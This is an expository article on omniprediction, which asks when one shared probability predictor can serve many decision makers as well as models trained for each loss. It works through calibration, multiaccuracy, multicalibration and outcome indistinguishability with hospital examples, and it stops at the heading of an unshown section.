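# One predictor for many decisions: when a shared model can match models trained for each task

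## What does it mean for one predictor to serve many decisions?

Omniprediction is a goal in machine learning theory: to train one model that estimates the probability of an event well enough that people making different decisions can all use it, each doing nearly as well as with a model trained for that decision alone. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and the name. Whoever trains a model normally picks a loss, which measures how bad a prediction or action turns out to be once the outcome is known, and then looks for the model with the lowest average loss. But they often cannot know the losses of the people who will use the model. An infection risk low enough for a walk outdoors may be too high for a shift in a nursing home, and a treatment that nobody has developed yet will have its own loss.

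One predictor often serves many decisions. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, mention weather offices and epidemic forecasters, who issue one probability to the whole public, and language models that come with an estimate of how likely an answer is to contain an error. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, describe an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary who all want the probability that a patient will suffer some adverse medical event. Their paper also covers users who care only about certain groups of patients. The doctor must act quickly and cares about making the right decision, while the actuary cares about the probability itself. The planner might be deciding whether to arrange extra follow-up care, and might regard a missed case as much worse than a wasted appointment.

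Let x be everything the hospital has on record about a patient, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor p is a function that maps x to p(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that y is 1. The Bayes predictor, p*, gives the true probability of the event given x. The value p*(x) can be thought of as the share of patients who have the event among a vast number with exactly the same record. The hospital never observes that share. It observes only each patient's record and, later, whether the event happened.

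Each user chooses an action a. The doctor and the planner have two actions each, while the actuary can choose any number from 0 to 1. A loss ℓ(a, y) measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose a user takes the prediction at face value and treats y as a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. Action a then has an expected loss of p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0), and the user should take whichever action makes this smallest:

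k_ℓ(p) = the action a that minimises p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0)

The function k_ℓ is the post-processing rule for the loss ℓ. A user can work it out from the loss alone, without patient records or further training. By contrast, someone who reuses features learned by a large model normally has to fit something to new examples. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, compare post-processing to type-checking in a programming language, because different losses call for different kinds of output.

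The actuary has squared loss, (a − y)². The expected loss is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which rearranges to (a − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the term (a − p)² depends on the action, and it is zero when a = p. So the actuary should report the prediction p unchanged.

The doctor has 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. Intervening is wrong with probability 1 − p and holding back is wrong with probability p, so the doctor should intervene when p is above 1/2. The same cut-off appears if we replace the actuary's squared loss with the absolute loss |a − y|. The expected loss is then p + a(1 − 2p), which is linear in a and therefore lowest at an endpoint. So although absolute loss looks similar to squared loss, an actuary with absolute loss should report 1 when p is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below.

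For the planner the two kinds of error have different costs. Let a false alarm cost θ and a miss cost 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has expected loss θ(1 − p), since it goes wrong only if the event doesn't happen. Not acting has expected loss (1 − θ)p. Acting is better when

θ(1 − p) < (1 − θ)p

and adding θp to both sides leaves θ < p. The planner should act when the predicted probability exceeds θ. At θ = 1/2 this is the doctor's rule again.

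Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version of this rule for machine learning, which is to estimate the probabilities and then choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Medical statisticians also use the rule in reverse, to infer relative costs from a person's cut-off. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. Clinicians already apply more than one cut-off to a single risk score. Under the 2026 US lipid guideline, as the American Heart Association summarises it, they should offer lipid-lowering treatment to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 5% or more, and can reasonably offer it from 3% after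 a discussion with the patient. By the cost-threshold rule, a 5% cut-off implies that a miss costs 19 times as much as a needless treatment, and a 3% cut-off implies about 32 times as much.

For a patient with p = 0.3, the planner, with θ = 0.2, has expected loss 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 from arranging follow-up and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 from not arranging it, so the planner arranges it. The doctor, with θ = 0.5, has expected loss 0.35 from intervening and 0.15 from not intervening, so the doctor does not intervene. The actuary records 0.3. All three are right, provided that 0.3 is a good prediction.

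### The definition of an omnipredictor

That proviso needs a yardstick. Let L be the family of losses that users might have. Let H be a benchmark class: a set of rules h, each of which maps a patient's record x straight to an action. H might contain every linear scoring rule, say, or every decision tree up to a certain depth. A predictor p is an (L, H, ε)-omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

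E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here E is the average over the population of patients. The left side is the average loss of a user who applies the post-processing rule to the shared predictions. The right side is the average loss of the best rule in H for that user, plus a tolerance ε. The user's excess loss is the difference between the two average losses, and the definition requires it to be at most ε for every user.

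The predictor p has to be the same for every loss, but the best rule h can change with the loss. The planner's decisions are compared with the best rule for planners, and the doctor's with the best rule for doctors. So a specialised model from H, trained for one loss, can beat the shared predictor by at most ε. The definition doesn't rule out that a specialised model from a richer class might beat it by more. The predictor may lie outside H, and it usually has to be more complicated than the rules in H. Gopalan and colleagues originally allowed the post-processing step to be any function of the prediction, but later papers, including that of Okoroafor and colleagues, fix it to be k_ℓ.

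The Bayes predictor p* satisfies the definition with ε = 0, however large L is. Among patients with record x, y is 1 with probability p*(x). By construction, the action k_ℓ(p*(x)) has the smallest expected loss under that probability, so no rule can do better on that record, and its expected loss is at most that of h(x). Averaging over all records preserves this inequality. The argument holds for any ℓ and h, so p* is an omnipredictor for every family of losses and every benchmark class.

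Learning p* directly, without using H, can take too much data. Gibbs and Tibshirani compared a predictor p with p* over every loss with values between 0 and 1. The worst-off user's excess loss is at most twice the average distance between p(x) and p*(x), and at least 1/210 of the square of that average. A predictor that serves every user nearly as well as p* must therefore be close to p*. If a record consists of m numerical features, and we know only that p* changes at a bounded rate as they vary, then with n examples the average distance cannot in general fall faster than n^(−1/(m+2)). Leaving constants aside, reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about a thousand examples with one feature and about a trillion with ten, and hospital records have far more than ten features.

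A benchmark class makes the task feasible by lowering the target. How much it lowers the target depends on which rules the class contains. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, and the record shows which half each patient is in. If H contains only rules that treat all patients alike, a predictor that gives everyone the average risk, 0.3, is a perfect omnipredictor for every loss. This is because the average loss of taking action a for every patient is 0.3·ℓ(a, 1) + 0.7·ℓ(a, 0), and k_ℓ(0.3) is the action that minimises it.

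Put rules that can tell the two halves apart into H and the picture changes, though not for everyone:

- The planner (θ = 0.2) arranges follow-up for all patients, at an average loss of 0.14. Arranging it only for the high-risk half would cost 0.09, so the excess loss is 0.05.
- The actuary's average squared loss is 0.21, where reporting 0.1 and 0.5 would give 0.17. The excess loss is 0.04.
- The doctor (θ = 0.5) intervenes for nobody, at an average loss of 0.15. No rule does better, because at a risk of 0.5 intervening and holding back cost the same.

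So the lazy predictor works perfectly for the doctor but fails for the other two. An omnipredictor for the larger H has to work for all three.

### Calibration

The lazy predictor does have one virtue. Among the patients to whom it gives 0.3, which is all of them, the event happens in 30% of cases. A predictor is calibrated if this holds for each value v that it outputs:

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

When a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains why this lets a decision maker take the forecasts at face value. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, the best policy would be to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the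 forecasts are only calibrated and the decision maker has no other information, the same policy is best, and its expected loss is the same as if the forecasts were the true probabilities.

Calibration doesn't make predictions informative. Always announcing the average is calibrated, and so is p*. In the hospital above, a high-risk patient gets 0.3 from one calibrated predictor and 0.5 from another, because the two numbers are averages over different sets of patients. The planner who acts on the lazy forecast loses exactly the 0.14 that the forecast implies. But the forecast omits a distinction that the record contains, and only the comparison with H reveals this. Calibration is also not part of the definition of an omnipredictor. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor can be uncalibrated.

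### Sample complexity and the meaning of "lossless"

Even one user with one loss needs data to learn a good rule. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples, here patient records with known outcomes, needed to bring the excess loss below ε. For a single 0-1 loss, Gibbs and Tibshirani cite the classical result that, with n examples, the best excess loss any method can guarantee is of order √(d/n). Here d is the VC dimension of H, which measures how rich the class is by the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Setting √(d/n) equal to ε gives n of order d/ε², so the baseline for a fixed class is of order 1/ε² examples.

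ε is squared because of sampling noise. An average over n yes-or-no outcomes typically differs from the true rate by about 1/√n, so telling apart two rules whose losses differ by ε takes about 1/ε² cases. Cutting the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number of cases needed by 25. Choosing the rule in H with the fewest errors on the sample is enough to achieve this 1/ε² scaling, a result that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces to 1994 work by Michel Talagrand.

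This is a worst-case figure that holds for any population. If some rule in H makes no errors, about 1/ε examples suffice, ignoring the dependence on d. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) determined, up to constant factors, how the rate changes between these two cases as the error of the best rule grows. Outcomes such as hospital readmission are noisy enough that 1/ε² is the relevant baseline.

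A shared predictor is lossless if it matches this baseline up to logarithmic factors, meaning that about 1/ε² examples are enough to bring its excess loss below ε for every loss in L at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues use "nearly lossless" in much the same sense. The allowance for logarithms is small. At ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm of 1/ε is below 5, whereas needing 1/ε³ examples instead of 1/ε² would take a hundred times as much data. "Lossless" is also relative to H. The lazy forecast of 0.3 loses nothing compared with rules that treat all patients alike, no matter how much the planner could save by separating the two halves.

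Okoroafor and colleagues proved that a learning method can meet this standard for a very broad family of losses, even though nobody specifies the losses during training. Their predictor has to randomise, so two patients with identical records can receive different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed this drawback and reached the same rate with a predictor that always gives the same record the same probability.

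## Why does a model trained for one loss often fail for another?

A model trained for one loss keeps the distinctions between patients that matter for that loss and can erase others. Suppose a hospital has three groups of patients. Group 1 is a quarter of the patients, each with a true risk of 0.9. Group 2 is half, with a risk of 0.4, and group 3 is the last quarter, with a risk of 0.1. The benchmark class H contains four rules: treat group 1 only, treat groups 1 and 2, treat everyone, and treat no one. The doctor treats a patient by intervening, and the planner does so by arranging follow-up. As before, a false alarm has a loss of θ and a miss has a loss of 1 − θ, with θ = 0.5 for the doctor and θ = 0.2 for the planner.

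If the doctor treats only group 1, false alarms in that group add 1/4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0125 to the average loss. Misses add 1/2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 in group 2 and 1/4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0125 in group 3. The total is 0.125. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Doctor (θ = 0.5) | Planner (θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Treat groups 1 and 2 | 0.175 | 0.085 |
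| Treat everyone | 0.275 | 0.110 |
| Treat no one | 0.225 | 0.360 |

A hospital that trains a model for the doctor, with plenty of data, gets the rule "treat group 1". The planner then wants to use the model, but it only outputs yes or no. The hospital therefore recalibrates it, replacing each output with the share of patients with that output who had the event. This share is 0.9 for patients with a yes and (1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.1) / (3/4) = 0.225/0.75 = 0.3 for the others.

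The new predictor is perfectly calibrated. But both 0.9 and 0.3 are above the planner's cut-off of 0.2, so the planner treats everyone, and its loss is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. That is 29% higher than the loss of 0.085 from a rule trained for the planner, which would have treated only groups 1 and 2.

Better post-processing wouldn't help, because groups 2 and 3 have the same prediction and the planner has to treat both or neither. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. They showed that the best decision rule that uses only a model's score is to recalibrate the score and apply the cost threshold. They call the remaining loss grouping regret, because it comes from people with different risks sharing one score.

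How much this grouping adds to the loss depends on the user's cut-off θ. The expected losses of treating and not treating a patient with risk p differ by |θ − p|, so each patient whose prediction falls on the wrong side of the cut-off adds that much. Merging groups 2 and 3 doesn't increase the doctor's loss, because their risks, 0.4 and 0.1, are both below the doctor's cut-off of 0.5. It does increase the loss for users with θ between 0.1 and 0.4, by at most 0.05, at θ = 0.3. The planner's rule can also fail the doctor. If the hospital recalibrates that rule instead, it predicts about 0.57 for groups 1 and 2 and 0.1 for group 3. The doctor then treats groups 1 and 2, at a loss of 0.175 instead of 0.125.

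Training for probabilities from the start would not help the planner if the hospital allows the predictor only one split, which divides the groups in order into two sets and gives each set its average risk. Splitting after group 1 gives an average squared loss of 0.180, and splitting after group 2 gives 0.207. Minimising squared loss therefore again produces predictions of 0.9 for group 1 and 0.3 for groups 2 and 3. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, leads to the same split. The remedy is to correct the predictor until its errors are uncorrelated with the benchmark rules, a condition called multiaccuracy, which here would require it to give groups 2 and 3 different predictions.

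### When the best direction changes with the costs

A predictor with only two values is obviously crude, but finer scores can fail in the same way. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each patient has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.1 and 1, and a true risk of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The risk is above θ when

(1 − θ)x₁ > θx₂

So each user's best rule is linear, with a boundary that would pass through the origin if extended. But the slope of the boundary depends on θ. The doctor should treat when x₁ > x₂, and the planner should treat when 4x₁ > x₂.

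Suppose the hospital trains a linear model for the doctor and obtains the score x₁ − x₂. One patient has measurements (0.1, 0.5) and another has (0.6, 1.0). Both score −0.4, but their risks are about 0.17 and 0.375. The planner should treat only the second patient, but can't tell the two apart from the score.

Two standard repairs are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. Both use only the score, so these two patients will get the same probability. Neither method can reverse the order of the scores, either. A third patient with measurements (0.1, 0.4) scores −0.3 and has a risk of 0.2, and both methods will give that patient at least as high a probability as the one whose risk is 0.375. The planner needs a score that weights the measurements differently, and fitting a curve to the existing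 score can't change those weights.

In *Learning Nested Halfspaces and Uphill Decision Trees*, Kalai (2007) studied risk functions of this kind, called nested halfspaces. A risk function is a nested halfspace if, for every t, the patients with risk at most t are exactly those on one side of a straight boundary. On an unbounded plane the boundaries would have to be parallel, because half-planes whose boundaries cross can't be nested. In the example the boundaries can fan out because they meet only at the origin, where there are no patients. Logistic regression applies an S-shaped curve to a single weighted sum of the measurements, so its boundaries are always parallel.

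Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, saw the effect in a similar artificial example, devised by Hand and Vinciotti in 2003. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 cases on a square, where the risk rises with the angle around one corner. Logistic regression's boundary for a cut-off of 0.3 was roughly parallel to the true boundary for 0.5. A linear model fitted with a loss that concentrates on cut-offs near 0.3 had a boundary close to the true one for 0.3.

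Their explanation uses proper losses, for which reporting the true probability is always an optimal prediction. Squared loss and log loss are proper, and so is the planner's loss if we score each prediction by the loss from the action it triggers. Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of planner's losses with different cut-offs θ. Squared loss weights all cut-offs equally, while log loss weights them in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a cut-off of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. If a model family can't get every cut-off right, these weights determine which users bear the errors.

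The effect on real data was smaller. Buja and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with a linear model tailored to cut-offs around 0.9, using 724 cases from a diabetes dataset and 200 random train-test splits for each method. The tailored model had significantly lower costs at a cut-off of 0.95. Its advantage was borderline at 0.9, and it did slightly worse at 0.5.

### Why the shared predictor lies outside the benchmark class

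In the two-measurement example, each linear rule orders the patients along one direction. The doctor and the planner need different directions, so no rule in H can serve both, however its output is post-processed. The three-group hospital has a simpler version of the same problem. The doctor needs to separate group 1 from group 2, and the planner needs to separate group 2 from group 3. A shared predictor must therefore output at least three values, but the rules in H output only two.

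A shared predictor also cannot always imitate the specialised rules one by one. In a small example from Gibbs and Tibshirani, a single measurement x is 0.05 for 10% of people, 0.45 for 60% and 0.85 for 30%, and the risks in these groups are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. A linear rule can treat only the people above some value of x or only those below it. At θ = 0.35 the best linear rule treats the upper two groups. At θ = 0.75 the ideal rule treats only the middle group, but no linear rule can do that. Wrongly treating the lowest group adds 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 to the loss, while wrongly treating the highest adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the best linear rule treats the lower two groups.

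No predictor can copy both rules, because it would have to give people with x = 0.05 a probability that is both at most 0.35 and above 0.75. But an omnipredictor only has to match each rule's loss, which it can do with different decisions. The Bayes predictor p* has the same loss as the linear rule at θ = 0.35 and a loss 0.045 lower at θ = 0.75.

### When ordinary training is enough

If the model family contains p*, these difficulties disappear, at least with enough data. Kalai gives the identity behind this for squared loss, for any predictor h:

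E[(h(x) − y)²] = E[(h(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(p*(x) − y)²]

The last term is noise in the outcomes, which no model can reduce, so minimising squared loss is the same as minimising the average squared distance from p*. If p* is in the family, it is the minimiser. In the three-group hospital, the noise term is 0.165, and the predictions 0.9 and 0.3 add 0.015 to it. If the hospital allows two splits instead of one, the minimum loss falls to 0.165, with predictions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. These predictions serve the doctor, the planner and the actuary equally well. Minimising log loss also recovers p*.

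The choice of loss still matters, because even in the richer family, minimising the doctor's 0-1 loss wouldn't necessarily recover p*. Any predictor that puts group 1 above 0.5 and the other two groups below it has the lowest possible 0-1 loss. With numerical outcomes, a model trained on squared loss may also fail for absolute loss, because squared loss is minimised by the mean and absolute loss by the median, and the mean doesn't determine the median.

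For more than two decades, practitioners have relied on something close to this argument when they train one probability model and apply a different cut-off for each cost. Elkan compared this practice with rebalancing the training data. To move a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 by rebalancing, for example, the modeller keeps only a quarter of the cases in which the event didn't happen. Elkan argued that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training once on the data as they are. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool that tunes a trained model's cut-off to a given cost, and its documentation cites Elkan's paper. But a tuned cut-off, like recalibration, can't separate groups 2 and 3 if they share a score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed that the two methods lead to the same decisions whenever the observed rate of the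 event never falls as the score rises.

Fitting a model first and optimising afterwards can work better or worse than choosing the model's parameters for the decision itself, depending on the model family. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches for a general class of optimisation problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. They proved that when the family contains the true distribution, fitting first leads to lower regret once there is enough data. Training for the decision does better when the family is wrong. However, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that fitting first can keep its advantage when the family is only slightly wrong.

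*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes that condition, a model family that contains the truth, as "rarely seen in reality". When the family doesn't contain the truth, ordinary training doesn't guarantee even calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) gives an example in which logistic regression produces miscalibrated predictions. Recalibration can fix that, but it doesn't remove the grouping regret. Richer families are more likely to contain the truth. Kalai gave an efficient algorithm that learns any nested halfspace whose risk doesn't change too abruptly, with an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of features. But this guarantee also assumes that the true risk is a nested halfspace.

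### Serving everyone without a benchmark class

Without a benchmark class, the shared predictor would have to do nearly as well as p* itself for every user, which is about as hard as estimating p*. With D for the average distance E|p(x) − p*(x)|, the bounds of Gibbs and Tibshirani for proper losses between 0 and 1 are

D²/210 ≤ worst excess loss ≤ 2D

To prove the upper bound, consider a patient with true risk q and prediction p. If the true risk were p, predicting p would be at least as good as predicting q, because the loss is proper. Changing the true risk from p to q changes the expected loss of each prediction by (q − p) times the difference between its loss when the event happens and its loss when it doesn't. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so each expected loss changes by at most |q − p|. Predicting p can therefore be worse than predicting q by at most 2|q − p|, and averaging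 over patients gives the upper bound of 2D.

The lower bound uses planners whose cut-offs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Whenever p(x) and p*(x) are far enough apart, some planner's cut-off falls between them, and that planner makes the wrong decision. The planners' excess losses add up to about D/2, minus a correction that shrinks as the number of planners grows. With about 7/D planners, the correction is small enough that at least one planner must have an excess loss of order D².

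For the three-group predictor with values 0.9 and 0.3, D is 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.1. The bounds on the worst excess loss are therefore 0.00005 and 0.2, and the planner with θ = 0.3 has an excess loss of 0.05. The constant 210 makes the lower bound weak in practice. Even if the worst excess loss is 0.0001, the bound implies only that D is below about 0.15.

Estimates of p* improve slowly with more patients when records have many features. Suppose each record has m numerical features, and the hospital divides the space of possible records into cells of width w and estimates one risk per cell. If p* changes at a bounded rate, it varies by about w within a cell, so a single estimate per cell is off by about that much. Each cell holds about n·w^m patients, so sampling noise adds an error of about 1/√(n·w^m), which grows as the cells shrink. The two errors balance when w is about n^(−1/(m+2)).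 The total error is then also about n^(−1/(m+2)), the rate given earlier, and no method can improve on this rate in general.

The worst excess loss then can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(m+2)), by the lower bound. With ten features this is n^(−1/6), so cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes at least a million times as many patients. For a single 0-1 loss and a fixed benchmark class, the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many.

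## Which properties let one predictor replace the specialised models?

Since estimating p* takes too much data, a shared predictor will be wrong about many patients. It can still match the specialised models if its errors have no pattern that a rule in H could exploit. A patient's error is the outcome minus the prediction, y − p(x). A patient with a prediction of 0.3 always has an error of either 0.7 or −0.3, so the useful conditions concern the average error, either over the patients whom a rule would treat or over those who share a prediction.

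### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let each h in H have values between −1 and 1, and let H include the constant 1. A yes-or-no rule has the value 1 for the patients it treats and 0 for the rest. A predictor is multiaccurate for H, with tolerance α, if for every h in H

|E[h(x)·(y − p(x))]| ≤ α

For a yes-or-no rule, this expectation is the average error among the patients it treats, multiplied by their share of the population. So multiaccuracy means the predictor predicts about the right number of events among those patients, though it can still be wrong about each of them.

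Multicalibration is stricter. Call all the patients with the same prediction v a pool. The errors must now be uncorrelated with h within the pools:

average over v of |E[h(x)·(y − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α

Here each pool counts in proportion to its size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness condition, to prevent a model from being right about the whole population but wrong about a subgroup.

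If the errors balance within every pool, they also balance over all pools together, so multicalibration implies multiaccuracy. It also implies calibration, because H includes the constant 1. But a predictor can be multiaccurate and calibrated without being multicalibrated. Suppose half of the patients are women, and the hospital predicts 0.3 for half of the women and 0.7 for the other half, and does the same for men. Among women the event rates in the two pools are 0.4 and 0.6, and among men they are 0.2 and 0.8. The event rate in each pool as a whole matches the prediction, and half of the women have the event, which matches their average prediction. But 0.3 is too low for women and 0.7 is too high. For the rule "treat women", the multicalibration error is 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

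### The original theorem

In 2021, Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration for H is enough for omniprediction if the losses are convex in the action and change at a bounded rate. Suppose each prediction is the actual event rate in its pool, the multicalibration error is at most α, and no loss changes by more than B when the action changes by one unit. Then the predictor is an omnipredictor with tolerance 2αB.

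The planner's loss meets these conditions if we allow graded actions between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (treat). The loss from action a is then θa if the event doesn't happen and (1 − θ)(1 − a) if it does. Both are linear in a and therefore convex. Squared loss also meets the conditions, as does log loss on a log-odds scale.

The proof takes one pool at a time and compares an arbitrary rule h with the post-processed prediction.

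1. Among the patients in the pool who had the event, replace each action h(x) by the average of those actions. Do the same among the patients who didn't have it. No doctor could do this, since the outcomes are still unknown, but it gives a valid lower bound on the rule's loss. For a convex loss, the loss of an average action is never more than the average of the losses.
2. The pool now has two actions, one for each outcome. Multicalibration implies that h(x) has almost no covariance with y within the pool, so the two averages are almost equal. Replacing both by the average over the whole pool adds at most 2αB to the loss, averaged over the pools.
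3. The rule now takes a single action for the entire pool. The best single action for a pool with event rate v is k_ℓ(v), which is what post-processing gives.

So the rule can beat the shared predictor by at most 2αB. Building the predictor does not involve the loss, and the proof uses only the loss's convexity and rate of change.

To build such a predictor, an algorithm has to find the rules that still correlate with the predictor's errors. A weak learner for H is enough to do this. Whenever some rule in H has a correlation with the labels above a set threshold, a weak learner returns a rule with a smaller but still useful correlation. Weak learning is much easier than finding the best rule in H.

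The theorem also covers a larger benchmark class than H. Covariance is linear, so if the error is at most α for every rule in H, it is at most αW for any weighted sum of those rules in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most W. The tolerance becomes 2αBW. This larger class includes the kind of model that logistic regression or boosting builds from simple rules. In the earlier example with a risk of x₁/(x₁ + x₂), an omnipredictor for the class containing only x₁ and x₂ gets close to the lowest possible loss at every ratio of costs.

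The guarantee doesn't extend much further. Gopalan and colleagues showed that decisions based on a predictor that is multicalibrated for H can have a higher loss than simply treating patients when some h(x) in H passes a cut-off. For example, suppose a measurement is 0, 0.5 or 1, each for a third of the patients, and the corresponding risks are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The measurement has zero covariance with the outcome because the risk rises and then falls by the same amount. So a predictor that gives everyone 0.3 is perfectly multicalibrated for the measurement and for every linear function of it. The planner (θ = 0.2) then treats everyone, with a loss of 0.14. Treating only patients whose measurement is at least 0.5 has a loss of about 0.107.

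Non-convex losses cause the same failure. Suppose the action is the measurement itself, with 0.5 or more counting as treating and 0 as not treating. The numbers stay the same even if the loss changes linearly between 0 and 0.5 instead of jumping. But the loss is no longer convex, because it levels off after 0.5, so step 1 of the proof fails.

### A proof with simulated outcomes

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct argument that doesn't need convexity. It replaces each patient's outcome with ỹ, the result of a coin toss that lands on 1 with probability p(x). This gives a simulated hospital with the same patients but outcomes drawn from the predictor. In the simulated hospital, p is the Bayes predictor because it gives the true probability of each simulated outcome. Post-processing p therefore gives the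 lowest possible loss, for any loss and against any rule, by the same argument that applied to p* in the real hospital.

It remains to get from the simulated hospital to the real one. Suppose that replacing real outcomes by simulated ones changes the average loss by at most ε, both for the post-processed predictor and for each rule in H. Then, for every loss ℓ in L and every h in H,

E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), ỹ)] + ε

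≤ E[ℓ(h(x), ỹ)] + ε

≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + 2ε

The top line replaces real outcomes with simulated ones in the predictor's loss. The middle line holds because, by construction, no rule has a lower loss than the post-processed predictor in the simulated hospital. The bottom line replaces the simulated outcomes with real ones in the rule's loss. So p is an omnipredictor with tolerance 2ε.

The proof requires only that the gap between the rule's loss and the predictor's loss be about the same in the two hospitals. This property is called loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI. The name comes from Dwork and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed judging a predictor by whether statistical tests can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones. In loss OI, the tests compare losses.

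### What the two swaps require

Both swaps come down to conditions on the errors. Define

Δℓ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)

Δℓ(a) is the extra loss from action a if the event happens rather than not happening. For the actuary, Δℓ(a) = (a − 1)² − a² = 1 − 2a. For the planner, it is −θ for treating, because treatment is wasted only if the event doesn't happen, and 1 − θ for not treating.

Since y is 0 or 1, any loss can be written as ℓ(a, y) = ℓ(a, 0) + y·Δℓ(a). If a hospital chooses actions a(x) from the record, the term ℓ(a(x), 0) is the same in both hospitals and cancels. The simulated outcome ỹ averages p(x). So

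E[ℓ(a(x), y)] − E[ℓ(a(x), ỹ)] = E[Δℓ(a(x))·(y − p(x))]

For a benchmark rule, a(x) is h(x), and the swap changes the expected loss by at most ε if the errors are nearly uncorrelated with Δℓ(h(x)). This condition is multiaccuracy for the functions Δℓ(h(x)) rather than for h itself. For the shared predictor, a(x) is k_ℓ(p(x)), so the errors must be nearly uncorrelated with Δℓ(k_ℓ(p(x))), which is the same for all patients in a pool. If p is calibrated, the errors in each pool average zero, so the swap doesn't change the expected loss, whatever the loss function.

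The recalibrated model in the three-group hospital is calibrated but not multiaccurate. Its errors have a correlation of 1/2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.05 with the rule "treat groups 1 and 2", because it predicts 0.3 for group 2, whose risk is 0.4. Because the model is calibrated, the planner's loss from acting on it is 0.11 in both the simulated and the real hospital. The rule's loss is 0.135 in the simulated hospital, where treating everyone looks better, but only 0.085 in the real one, so the simulation overstates the rule's loss by 0.05. Only one predictor is multiaccurate for all four rules in H, and it predicts 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three groups.

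Multiaccuracy alone is no better. In the hospital where half of the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have 0.5, suppose H contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one". A predictor that swaps the two halves, giving 0.5 to the low-risk patients and 0.1 to the high-risk ones, gets the average right and is therefore multiaccurate. A planner who acts on it has a loss of 0.09 in the simulated hospital. In the real one, the planner treats the wrong half and has a loss of 0.29, while treating everyone would give a loss of 0.14.

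Together, the two conditions can be much stronger than either alone. The 2023 paper by Gopalan and colleagues gives an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B, whose four combinations are equally common. The risk is 0 for patients with neither feature, 1 with only A, 1/2 with only B, and 0 with both. Multiaccuracy for the presence and absence of each feature leaves one number t undecided:

| Patient has | True risk | Multiaccurate prediction |
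|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | t |
| only A | 1 | 1 − t |
| only B | 1/2 | 1/2 − t |
| both | 0 | t |

Patients with neither feature and patients with both get the same prediction t, and none of them has the event, so calibration requires t = 0, which gives p*. (At t = 1/4 or t = 1/2, patients with a third combination of features also get the prediction t, but the event rates among all patients with that prediction are then 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, not t.) No increasing curve applied to a weighted sum of A and B can produce these risks, because B raises the risk of patients without A and lowers the risk of patients with A. So a linear score followed by Platt scaling or isotonic regression cannot always be both calibrated and multiaccurate, whatever weights the hospital chooses.

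### Why threshold calibration is enough

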